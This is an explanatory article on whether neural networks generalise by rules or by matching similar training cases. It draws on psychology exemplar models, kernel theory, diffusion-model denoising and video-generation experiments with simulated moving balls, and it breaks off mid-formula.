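# Case-based generalisation in neural networks: matching similar training examples instead of learning rules

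## Generalising by rule and generalising by similar cases

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training shows the network many examples and adjusts the weights until its outputs fit them. The goal is generalisation, meaning correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. In rule-based generalisation, the network applies a relation that holds for every input, whether or not training contained anything similar. In case-based generalisation, it reproduces the outcome of the training examples most like the new input. Researchers have looked for this difference in transformers (the network design behind large language models) doing arithmetic, and in video generators continuing clips of simple moving objects. Both methods usually give good answers for inputs close to the training data, but only the rule is reliable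 for inputs far from it.

### A toy task

Three objects move at constant speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. In two seconds they travel 2, 4 and 6 metres. How far does an object moving at 5 metres per second travel in the same time? Someone who has noticed that the distance is twice the speed will answer 10 metres, while someone who copies the distance of the most similar object, the one moving at 3 metres per second, will answer 6.

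| Speed of the new object | Rule (twice the speed) | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 2.9 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 3.2 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 6 |

A longer list helps only within the range it covers. If it has an entry every 0.01 metres per second from 1 to 3, any speed in that range is within 0.005 metres per second of an entry. The nearest-case answer is then off by at most a centimetre, so the two strategies give nearly the same answers. At 5 metres per second, the nearest case still gives 6 metres, which is 4 metres too low.

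The listed objects are the training data, and the objects in the table are the test data, which are held back from training to check what the learner picked up. A test input is in-distribution if it comes from the same range as the training data (2.1 and 2.9) and out-of-distribution if it comes from outside that range (3.2, 5 and 10). Interpolation means predicting between training examples, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them.

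With one feature, it is easy to see whether a new case lies between the training examples. With several, "between" is usually taken to mean inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. For the three speeds, the hull is the range from 1 to 3. Suppose the objects also vary in size, and the training set contains a slow small one, a slow large one and a fast small one. The hull is then a triangle, and a fast large object falls outside it, although training covered both its speed and its size. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) call success on such new pairings combinatorial generalisation and place it between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. A case inside the hull may still have no training example near it. If training covers speeds from 1 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3, an object at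 speed 2 is inside the hull, but the nearest training speeds are 1.5 and 2.5.

Psychologists have given people almost exactly this task. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) had 108 students learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects arousal, over 200 trials with feedback. The training amounts ran only from 30 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. For one group the hidden relation was y = 2.2x + 30, so an amount of 100 should give 250, while a learner who repeats the response to the nearest trained amount would stop at about 184. The students extrapolated well beyond the responses they had learned and got the general shape of the relation right, though with some systematic errors. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, however, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues found that after similar training some people extrapolate as though they had learned only the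 trained pairs, and others as though they had worked out the function.

The successful students need not have stored a rule during training. The extrapolation-association model, a hybrid, best fitted the data of DeLosh and colleagues. It learns only associations between inputs and responses, and adds a straight-line extrapolation when a new input requires one. On the toy task, a learner of roughly this kind would take the two nearest entries, note the rise from 4 to 6 as the speed goes from 2 to 3, and continue the line to 10 at speed 5. It would then give the same answer as the rule, despite having stored only cases.

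### What a video model has to continue

In the video version of the task, the network receives the opening frames of a clip, called conditioning frames, and must generate the rest. It isn't given the speed of a moving ball, but Kang and colleagues provide three frames, which are enough to determine the speed from how far the ball moves between them.

The generator is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. A separate network first compresses each video into a smaller block of numbers, called the latent. To produce a new clip, the diffusion model starts from random noise in place of the latent. It also receives the conditioning frames, padded with blanks to the full length of the clip, and a mask marking which frames are given. It removes noise in steps until a clean latent remains, and a decoder turns that latent into pictures. The model processes all the frames together at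 each step, so it doesn't have to compute each moment from the one before, as a physics simulator would.

The procedure doesn't force the model to calculate a speed and multiply it by time, because training rewards continuations that look like the training clips. If the opening frames show a ball moving faster than any ball in training, a rule-following model would keep the ball at that speed, while a case-matching model would shift it to the motion of a slower ball from training. Kang and colleagues call the second behaviour "case-based", describe it as "mimicking the closest training example", and report finding it in their models.

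### Memorising, matching cases, following a rule

People often use "memorisation" for both verbatim memorisation and case-based generalisation. Verbatim memorisation is reproducing a training example, like a table that has entries only for speeds 1, 2 and 3 and so has no answer for speed 2.5. Case-based generalisation does give an answer, and the output may not be in any training set. For example, a video model can draw a ball at a new position while taking the ball's motion from similar training clips. Showing that a generated clip is not a copy of a training clip therefore rules out verbatim memorisation but not case matching. A good score on held-out inputs from the training range doesn't rule out case matching either, because the nearest-case strategy also scores well there.

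In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) define the two kinds of generalisation by an experiment. They remove the training examples that resemble test questions the model answers correctly, then retrain the model and test it on the same questions. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was relying on those examples and counts as case-based. If accuracy holds up however the data is split, the model is probably rule-based. The remaining training data must still contain what a learner needs to find the rule, such as every symbol that appears in the test. By this standard, they judged the transformers they trained on five simple maths tasks to be case-based.

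Hu and colleagues' claim about case-based reasoning concerns only how a transformer's answers depend on what its training contained. They do not mean that the network looks anything up, and a transformer has weights but no store of past cases. The phrase "case-based reasoning" is older. It began as a theory of human cognition, as Hahn and Chater (1998) recount in *Understanding Similarity*, and it also names a family of AI programs that keep a store of past cases and consult it.

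An experimenter learns more when a learner fails this test than when it passes. If the experimenter deletes every speed between 1.8 and 2.2 from the long list and then asks about speed 2, a learner that copies one neighbour answers 3.6 or 4.4, and the error reveals the copying. A learner that averages the neighbours on both sides correctly answers 4 without using any rule. The test also compares two networks, one trained with the similar examples and one without, so it shows what a training procedure produces from a data set and gives only indirect evidence of what happens inside a single trained network.

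Following a rule takes some memory too. Adding 42 and 57 by columns requires knowing that 2+7 is 9 and that 4+5 is 9. Hu and colleagues call such facts "unit rules" and define a model as rule-based if the set of unit rules it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it. Column addition meets this definition because there are 100 ordered pairs of digits, each with or without a carry, so 200 facts are enough for numbers of any length. A model that can add 42 and 57 only because that exact sum was in its training data needs a separate fact for every sum. That means 10,000 facts for numbers below 100 and a million for numbers below 1,000, with no limit as the numbers get longer.

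The criterion is clear at the extremes but less reliable in between. A learner might add by columns but have to learn every column fact separately, including those with a carry. If its training never contained 4+4+1 in the tens column, it will get 42+43 right and 47+48 wrong. Hu and colleagues saw this pattern in transformers they had trained to write out each step. There are only 200 column facts, which are easy to cover, and this suggests a rule-based learner with a gap in its training data. The removal test suggests a case-based one, since deleting some examples made it fail. Hu and colleagues classify it as case-based because the model repeats steps it has seen without extending them. But removing a unit rule such as 4+4+1 arguably violates their own condition that training must supply what the rule needs.

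Rule-based and case-based generalisation are better treated as two ends of a scale. A learner's position on it depends on the size of the pieces it reuses and how freely it recombines them. The learner here falls between the two ends, because it generalises further than one that matches whole sums but less far than one that has learned that a carry adds one to any column.

### Do rules and similarity differ in kind?

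Cognitive scientists were arguing long before transformers about whether the contrast means anything at all. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, set out the worry as a pair of reductions. "Find the closest stored case and copy its outcome" is itself a rule, so similarity seems to be a special case of rules. Conversely, take any rule R and define the dissimilarity of two inputs as

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise.

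Any rule can be restated as matching by similarity if inputs count as similar when the rule puts them in the same category. Under a rule that sorts numbers into odd and even, 8 and 1,006 are perfectly similar, while 8 and 9 are completely different.

They address this by looking at how a system matches a new item to what it has stored. A match can be strict (all or nothing) or partial (a matter of degree). The stored item can be as specific as the new one, or more abstract, leaving out most of its details. Suppose the new item is large, brown and furry, has teeth, and barks.

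| | Stored item is more abstract | Stored item is equally specific |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | Rule: anything furry that barks is a dog | Memory bank: an answer only for items already stored |
| Partial match | Some prototype theories: enough features from a list of typical ones | Similarity: the most similar stored animal was a dog |

The memory bank amounts to verbatim memorisation. The scheme also prevents either kind of generalisation from being reduced to the other. D is not an ordinary similarity measure, because it has no degrees and gives its best score to pairs that are not identical. A system with the explicit rule "copy the closest case" would be using a rule about how to match, and that rule is so general that calling the system rule-based because of it would be uninformative.

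Under this solution, standard neural networks trained by back-propagation, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, generalise neither by rule nor by similar cases. Hahn and Chater require the matching to involve an actual representation of the rule or the case. A motorist who stops at a red light knows the traffic law, whereas planets move as Newton's laws describe without any representation of those laws. Standard networks store no past inputs, and although they give similar outputs for similar inputs, Hahn and Chater don't count activity flowing through weights as a comparison with anything.

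One can accept all of that and still use the words for networks, provided they describe behaviour. The definition by removal of similar examples already meets this condition. The restriction matters, and psychologists have had to learn it with human subjects. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) warn against equating a successful generalisation with any particular mechanism, since several mechanisms can produce the same judgement.

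Other researchers argue that rule-based and similarity-based generalisation differ only in degree. A decision is more rule-like when it rests on few features of the input, and more similarity-like when it rests on many or all of them. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, used this idea to measure how learners generalise. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. A rule learner ignores shape, because feps come in both shapes, and uses colour to label the circle a dax. A learner that weighs overall similarity has no clear answer, because the green circle shares one feature with the dax and one with a fep. On a simple two-feature version of the problem, linear models behaved like the rule learner, while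 models that predict from overall similarity to the training points showed no clear preference. Neural networks fell in between, with larger networks closer to the similarity end.

That is decent evidence for a scale, at least in problems with an irrelevant feature to ignore. But counting features fails as a general account of rules. In the toy task, both strategies use the only feature, speed, yet they give different answers, 10 and 6. Column addition is also a counterexample, because it depends on every digit of both numbers and is still a clear example of a rule.

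Some human data suggest that generalising by rule differs in kind from generalising by similar cases. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Casale and colleagues in which people learned to sort lines by length and slope, then were shown lines from a region they had never trained on. The learning carried over to the new region when a single feature decided the category, which made the rule easy to put into words, but not when the boundary was hard to verbalise. Later studies found the same failure in macaques and pigeons. Other researchers argue that following a verbal rule is just similarity with attention fixed on one dimension, and the question remains open in psychology.

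The most radical reply is that rules and similarity can be the same calculation. Tenenbaum argued that both are special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs hypotheses by how probable the data make them. He allowed that the distinction may still be useful for describing the algorithms that approximate Bayesian learning. For numerical relations like the one in the toy task, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, used a known mathematical equivalence to show that fitting an explicit function and predicting from similarity are two ways of describing the same solution.

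A simpler result, related to theirs, can be worked out on the toy task. The best straight line through the origin for the three training points has slope (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 28/14 = 2, which gives 10 at speed 5. The same prediction can be written as a sum over the stored cases, with 5/14 of the first distance, 10/14 of the second and 15/14 of the third, or 10/14 + 40/14 + 90/14 = 10. This sum uses the past distances instead of a slope, and weights each one by the product of its speed and the new speed, divided by 14.

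Hahn and Chater would not call that product a similarity, because their criteria require similarity to be highest between identical things, and the product makes speed 1 "more similar" to speed 3 than to itself. Their objection is fair, and it helps explain why the answers 10 and 6 differ even though both come from the training cases. In the nearest-case answer, the closest cases determine the output, so it can never leave the range of distances already seen. In the straight-line answer, the weights on the training cases grow with the new speed, and so does the output. Training examples always shape a network's output, so its answer at speed 5 depends on how their influence changes as the new speed moves further from theirs.

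## How training makes predictions depend on similar examples

Psychologists studying how people categorise things developed formulas in which a remembered example has less influence the less it resembles the new item. Formulas of the same form appear in machine learning, both in methods that predict directly from stored examples and in the mathematics of diffusion models.

### Exemplar models in psychology

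In an exemplar model, people judge a new item by its similarity to remembered items, without using a summary of the category. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed scoring two items on each feature with a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means they match and 0 means they differ decisively. The similarity of the two items is the product of these numbers. The probability of putting a new item in category A is its summed similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to all stored items.

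Because the numbers are multiplied, one decisive difference can outweigh any amount of agreement. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but people don't classify it as one. Multiplication also favours one close match over several middling ones. Suppose every difference contributes a factor of 0.3. If one member of a category differs from the new item on one feature and another member differs on three, the category's score is 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. If both members differ on two features, the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although the total number of differences is the same.

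Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 extended this to features that vary continuously. In a common version, the similarity of items x and y is

s(x, y) = exp(−c × Σ wₘ |xₘ − yₘ|)

Here |xₘ − yₘ| is the difference on feature m, wₘ is that feature's weight, and c sets how fast similarity falls as the differences grow. The weights add up to 1, so attending more to one feature means attending less to the others. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each feature still contributes a factor between 0 and 1, as in Medin and Schaffer's rule.

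When a new input matches different stored examples on different features, the feature weights determine which example influences the prediction more. Suppose a model has stored a slow small object and a fast large one, and then sees a fast small one. Let each mismatch count as a difference of 1, with c = 4. If size has weight 0.75 and speed 0.25, the similarity to the slow small object is exp(−1) = 0.37 and the similarity to the fast large one is exp(−3) = 0.05. The model then bases its prediction on the slow small object 88% of the time. With the weights swapped, it does so 12% of the time. A feature-conflict test uses an input like this one, which matches one training group on one feature and another group on a second. Kang and colleagues used such tests to rank the features that their video models match on.

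An exemplar model, which stores only the members of a category, can also classify the category's central pattern, or prototype, well because it is similar to many of those members. This offers another explanation for many experiments in which people learned to sort patterns and then classified an unseen prototype about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on. Many psychologists had taken that result as evidence that people store the prototype. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer found that their exemplar model fitted people's answers better than models that add up evidence from separate features, a class that includes prototype theories.

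An exemplar model that puts all its weight on one feature sorts new items exactly as a one-feature rule would. Medin and Schaffer allow for this, since someone testing the idea that red cards belong in category A may remember little about the cards' shapes. The formula can therefore describe much of the range between matching cases and following rules, but only for choosing among categories the learner already knows. Predicting a quantity is harder because the correct answer may lie outside the range of remembered values.

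### Predicting with a kernel

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine predicts with a sum over the training examples,

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

where training sets the coefficients aᵢ and the constant b. The definition requires a kernel to be symmetric and to meet a technical condition called positive semi-definiteness. It doesn't require the score to be highest for identical inputs, so a kernel may fail the test that Hahn and Chater set for a similarity measure.

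The Gaussian kernel passes that test. It equals exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²), where σ is the width, so it is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The simplest way to use it is to average the known outcomes, weighting each by its kernel value. In the toy task, objects at speeds 1, 2 and 3 travel 2, 4 and 6 metres. For a new object at speed 5, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives these examples weights of 0.0003, 0.011 and 0.135. The weighted average is about 5.8 metres, whereas the rule of doubling the speed gives 10.

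One can also fit the coefficients so the sum matches the training data exactly. The table compares both uses of the Gaussian kernel with a fitted linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x × x′. Both fitted sums have b = 0.

| Speed | Gaussian kernel, weighted average | Gaussian kernel, fitted sum | Linear kernel, fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 20 |

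The linear column follows the rule. All three columns are sums over the same three examples, but they give very different predictions at speed 10, so the prediction depends on the kernel and on how it is used in the sum.

The two Gaussian columns both use a kernel that fades as inputs move apart, but they fail in different ways, which matters for networks. The average stays within the range of known outcomes, and far from the training cases it approaches the outcome of the nearest one. The fitted sum can leave that range, because only b remains once every kernel value has faded to nothing. With b = 0, the prediction falls to 0. Setting b to 4, the average distance in training, and refitting the coefficients gives a prediction of 4.3 at speed 5, and the prediction approaches 4 as the speed rises.

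### Writing a trained network as a sum over its examples

A neural network has no list of examples to compare with, but its training does. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output at input x, a list of how much the output would change if each weight were nudged. With squared error and a small step size ε, one training step changes the output at x by approximately

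ε × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) × ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

where yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the remaining error on example i. The last factor, the dot product of two gradients, is the tangent kernel. It is large when the weight changes that raise the output at xᵢ also raise it at x. So every step adds a sum over training examples, weighted by a kernel that belongs to the network.

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs w × speed. The gradient of its output with respect to w is the speed, so its tangent kernel is the linear kernel. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.01, the first step raises w by 0.01 × (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6) = 0.28. This raises the prediction at speed 5 from 0 to 1.4, with the three examples contributing 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. More steps bring w to 2 and the prediction to 10.

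In larger networks the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved an exception for fully connected networks (every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) with random initial weights. If the layers are infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitesimal, the kernel is fixed before training starts and stays constant. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide, fully trained network gives the same predictions as kernel regression if its units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise.

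Domingos dropped the assumption of infinite width in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). He added up the tangent kernel along the path the weights take in training and called the total the path kernel. If a model's output varies smoothly with its weights, then in the limit of infinitesimal training steps, its final output is its initial output plus a sum over training examples weighted by the path kernel. Domingos concluded that deep networks effectively store their training examples in superposition and match new inputs against all of them at once. He also thought this explained why networks often fail as inputs move away from the nearest training example.

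The theorem is too general to support that reading, which would make case-based generalisation unavoidable for anything trained by gradient descent. It also covers the one-weight network above, which learns the rule and gives the right answer at any speed. Domingos notes that the path kernel of a linear model is the dot product, and that two inputs can be far apart and still have similar gradients. For example, the peaks of a sine wave can have similar gradients however far apart they are. Similarity in this sense may mean that the same rule applies to both inputs, much as Hahn and Chater's D restated any rule as a similarity.

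The formula also differs from an ordinary kernel machine because its coefficients aᵢ and constant b depend on the new input, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark on the theorem. An ordinary kernel machine fixes these numbers in training, so the kernel alone determines how each example's influence varies with the input. In Domingos's formula, some of that variation can come from the coefficients. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that the result behaves like a collection of kernel machines with no single kernel to analyse. They also show that training with the step sizes used in practice departs noticeably from the smooth path that the theorem assumes.

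Bell and colleagues fixed both problems for classifiers by following the training steps. They obtained a single exact kernel under certain conditions, one being that the network gives the same output for every input before training. On a small three-class problem, the predictions were highly confident even in regions far from any training point. So a network can be exactly a kernel machine while its training examples influence predictions on distant inputs, which is very different from looking up the nearest case.

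Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, tested Domingos's reading on tasks with a known perfect algorithm. In one task, the input was a row of 64 pixels with two lit, and the network had to report whether the middle pixel lay between them. The closest row in the training set can easily have a different answer from the input. A small network trained on 1,024 examples with plain gradient descent, which is close to the theorem's setting, was right on all 2,016 possible inputs.

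Courtois and colleagues trained a network on a harder task, filling in the space between pairs of lit pixels in a row of 128. They designed the network so that it could carry out the perfect algorithm, and trained it on rows with 10 lit pixels. When its layers were wide enough, its error on rows with 20 lit pixels was about one in ten million. Small changes to the design stopped it from learning the algorithm. A U-Net, a standard image network, learned the two-dimensional version almost perfectly but failed on shapes much more complicated than those in its training data.

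Courtois and colleagues take these results as support for Domingos, arguing that networks learn by similarity and that nothing guarantees they will extrapolate. The second claim is fair, but Domingos's theorem can't explain why one network found the algorithm and others missed it, since they were trained by similar methods and the theorem would apply to all of them. To predict what a network does far from its training data, one needs to know how its particular kernel behaves there.

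### What networks do beyond their data

Far enough from the origin in any fixed direction, each unit in a ReLU network stays either on or off, so the network's output becomes a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network, trained with squared error in the infinite-width setting, approaches a linear function along every direction from the origin. The gap in slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as inputs left the training range.

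The line may have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues proved that the network recovers a linear relation everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin and the number of examples grows without limit. When they restricted some features to positive values, or held one constant, the errors outside the training range were much larger. The toy task doesn't meet the condition because all its speeds are positive, so the theorem doesn't guarantee correct predictions at speed 5. A network could still predict correctly there, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

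When the true relation is curved, extending a straight line beyond the training data gives wrong predictions, even if the line starts with a good slope. Suppose the outcome is the square of the speed, so speeds 1, 2 and 3 give 1, 4 and 9. The line through the last two points gives 19 at speed 5, but the correct answer is 25. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Networks did better when their units resembled the target function. For example, networks built from tanh units, which follow an S-shaped curve, extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough.

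The theorem describes linear extrapolation, in which predictions can keep rising or falling indefinitely and are constant only if the slope is zero. Later papers sometimes miscite this work as showing that networks revert to the average of their training outputs. Linear extrapolation resembles the straight-line rule added in the extrapolation-association model, which DeLosh and colleagues fitted to human learners. It does not copy the nearest case.

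The evidence for reverting to a constant comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* by Katie Kang (not the Kang of the video study), Setlur and colleagues (2023). They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs or sketches of objects the networks had seen only in photographs. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the networks' outputs came to what they call the optimal constant solution, which is the best single answer for a network that has to ignore its input. For squared error this is the average training output (4 metres in the toy task), and for a classifier it is the list of class frequencies.

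Katie Kang and colleagues traced the effect to how signals pass through the layers. The weights of a trained network respond strongly to a small set of patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce patterns that overlap less with that set, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, much as the fitted Gaussian sum came to depend on b. In the networks they examined, the accumulated biases came close to the optimal constant solution.

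Their proofs cover only simplified ReLU classifiers. One theorem shows that signals outside a narrow set of patterns lose strength. Their measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs fall outside this set, but they haven't proved it. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network, and they can't yet fully explain when the effect occurs.

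The two results are compatible because they concern inputs that differ from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues move an input further out along a line, so its numbers keep growing. A sketch of a dog has numbers of about the same size as a photograph's, but in unfamiliar combinations. Katie Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size.

In the toy task, an answer of 10 at speed 5 is consistent with either the rule or a linear extrapolation that happens to be correct. An answer of 6 is consistent with copying the nearest case, and 4 with reverting to the average. A fast ball in a video doesn't fit either theory neatly, because only the spacing between its positions is new. Its pixels are no brighter than those of a slow ball, and the ball looks familiar in every frame.

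### The ideal denoiser

For diffusion models, one can calculate exactly what perfect training would produce. Each training step takes a clean example, adds random noise, and adjusts the network to recover the original. If the examples are x₁ to xₙ, the noisy input is z = xᵢ + σ × noise, where the noise follows the standard bell curve and σ is the noise level. Many examples could have produced the same z, so z alone doesn't determine which one was used.

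With squared error, the best answer is the average of the possible originals, each weighted by its probability given z. All the examples were equally likely before the noise was added. The probability of example i is therefore proportional to the chance that noise carried it to z, which for bell-curve noise is exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where ‖z − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two. The ideal denoiser is

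D(z) = Σ pᵢ xᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

This is the Gaussian weighted average from the toy task. The noise level is the kernel width, and the examples serve as both inputs and outcomes. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent formula for the score, the direction in which a denoising step should move.

In a one-dimensional case, the training set contains only the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The procedure for generating a new number starts with a noisy value at a high noise level and lowers the noise in steps. In a standard version, each time the noise level halves, the value moves halfway towards the denoiser's estimate. The table shows a run that starts at 9 with a noise level of 4.

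| Noise level | Noisy value z | Weight on 2 | Weight on 4 | Weight on 6 | Estimate D(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.00 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 6.88 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| 1 | 6.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5.80 |
| 0.5 | 5.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.25 | 5.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

When the last noise is removed, the value becomes 6, a training example. Early estimates blend several examples, but as the noise approaches zero, the nearest example gets all the weight unless z is exactly midway between two examples. At z = 5.2, for instance, 6 is slightly closer than 4. The weight on 6 is only 1.5 times the weight on 4 at noise level 1, but it is 5 times as large at 0.5 and more than 10¹⁷ times as large at 0.1. An ideally trained diffusion model would therefore only reproduce its training examples and could never generate other values, such as 5 or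 10.

### Why real diffusion models produce new outputs

Real diffusion models generate new images, so they must depart from the ideal denoiser. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes this departure to the design of convolutional networks, which compute each part of an image from a limited surrounding patch (locality) and do the same computation at every position (equivariance). Such a network can at best compare patches of the noisy image with patches of training images, rather than comparing whole images.

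Suppose three training images each have two halves, with values (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6). The ideal denoiser can output only these three images. A denoiser that handles each half separately can output 2, 4 or 6 for each, so it can produce nine images, six of them new. With ten independent parts, it could produce 59,049 images. In a real network, the parts are overlapping patches, which keeps neighbouring parts consistent. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

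Their formula has no trained weights. After they calibrated one setting that varies over the denoising process, it predicted the individual outputs of trained convolutional models on four image datasets, with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, treats the theory as close to an exact solution for such networks. This is strong evidence that the models match cases, which here are patches.

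The network freely recombines patches smaller than whole images, so it is closer to learning rules than a network that matches whole images. Equivariance also gives it some generality, because a pattern learned in one location can be used at every location. But in the example above, neither half can ever take the value 10.

Many current diffusion models are transformers, which can relate any part of an image to any other, so locality explains their new outputs less directly. Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on the geometry of noise, which doesn't rely on the design of the network. In an image with 10,000 independent numbers, noise of level 1 has a total length very close to 100. Noisy versions of a training image therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and at most noise levels the shells of different images don't overlap. Inside a shell, the ideal answer is the training image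 at its centre.

Song and colleagues found that a model for ImageNet, a large photo collection, leaves these shells after a few steps of generation. From then on, it denoises inputs of a kind that almost never occur in training. Larger models matched the ideal denoiser more closely inside the shells but less closely outside them, a pattern Song and colleagues call selective underfitting. When they added noise to a training image and had a large model remove it, the model returned the original unless the noise was very strong. The same network can therefore memorise its training images and still generate new ones.

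Selective underfitting also appeared with data from a bell-curve distribution, even though the true score is then a simple linear function that a network could have learned and applied everywhere. So a diffusion model won't necessarily follow a simple rule when one is available.

The length of training may matter too. Jacot and colleagues showed that in the infinite-width limit with squared error, a network learns the broadest patterns in its data fastest, and they suggested this as a reason for stopping training early. At low noise, the ideal denoiser changes sharply. In the three-number example, its output jumps from 4 to 6 as z passes 5. A network would need a long time to learn such jumps. Bonnaire and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that diffusion models produce good samples early in training and start memorising later, and that larger training sets delay memorisation further.

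None of these explanations relies on a learned rule to account for new outputs. Kamb and Ganguli identify what the outputs are made of, at least for convolutional networks. Selective underfitting explains where the freedom to produce something new arises, but not whether a network uses it to recombine training cases or to apply a general relation.

### Continuing a video from given frames

A video model that continues clips is trained on pairs of opening frames and complete clips. Conditioning on the opening frames limits what the ideal denoiser can predict. If only one training clip begins with a given set of frames, the ideal denoiser returns that clip at every noise level. If no training clip begins with those frames, the ideal denoiser's output is undefined, because the training loss never includes them.

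Suppose a model learns to generate the toy task's three distances from their speeds, and then receives speed 5. A model that generates 10 and a model that generates 6 could have exactly the same training loss. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias, meaning the solutions that the model's design and training favour when several fit the data. The image models that Song and colleagues studied are conditioned on a class, such as a breed of dog, that many training images share. The video model is instead conditioned on opening frames, so new frames put it outside its training data from the first denoising step.

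One can extend the ideal denoiser to new opening frames by assuming that the model treats similar frames as nearly interchangeable. The extended denoiser multiplies each training clip's weight by a kernel that measures how similar the clip's opening frames are to the new ones. At high noise, all clips fit the noisy latent about equally well, so the weights depend mainly on the opening frames. As the noise falls, the process settles on one clip. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on speed, a model given a speed of 5 would produce 6 metres in about 92% of runs and 4 metres in nearly all the others. The runs would average 5.8 metres, although no single run would produce that value.

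This would be pure case matching, and the kernel's feature weights would determine which clips a new one resembled. But the kernel is an assumption about the model's inductive bias, and the training objective doesn't require it.

The patch theory doesn't supply the missing explanation either. Kang and colleagues used a transformer in which every part of the latent can influence every other part across space and time, so the architecture doesn't restrict the model to local patches. Even if such a model did work with patches, a patch showing part of a ball in one frame wouldn't show the ball's speed. The patch would have to span several frames, and the model would then need a training example of that motion or some way of going beyond its examples.

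## Predicting motion at speeds and sizes never trained on

The mathematics of diffusion models leaves open how a video model will predict the motion of a ball that moves faster or slower than any in training. Kang and colleagues tested this using training videos made entirely with a simulator, so they knew exactly which speeds and sizes the data contained.

### The simulator and the error measure

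The simulator, Box2D, computes the motion of rigid objects in a flat world 10 units wide. Each video has 32 frames, 0.1 seconds apart, and shows one or two coloured balls on a plain background.

| Task | What happens | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform motion | A ball moves horizontally at constant speed | Radius and speed |
| Parabola | A ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls | Radius and starting speed |
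| Collision | Two balls move towards each other and bounce apart without losing energy | Both radii and both speeds |

In training, radii ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. The out-of-distribution test videos used new radii (0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0), new speeds (0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0), or both. All balls had the same density, so a ball's size revealed its mass. In the collision videos, the balls met only after the fourth frame, so the three conditioning frames showed both incoming speeds.

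The generators were diffusion transformers with 22.5, 89.5, 310 and 456 million weights. Kang and colleagues trained them from scratch because outsiders don't know how much physics the training videos of existing models contain. Only the network that compresses the videos was already trained, on ordinary images and videos, and they left it unchanged.

To score a generated video, a program finds each ball's centre by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels. It then works out the ball's velocity from how far the centre moves between frames. The error of a video is

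e = (1 / (N × |T|)) × Σᵢ Σₜ |vᵢₜ − v̂ᵢₜ|

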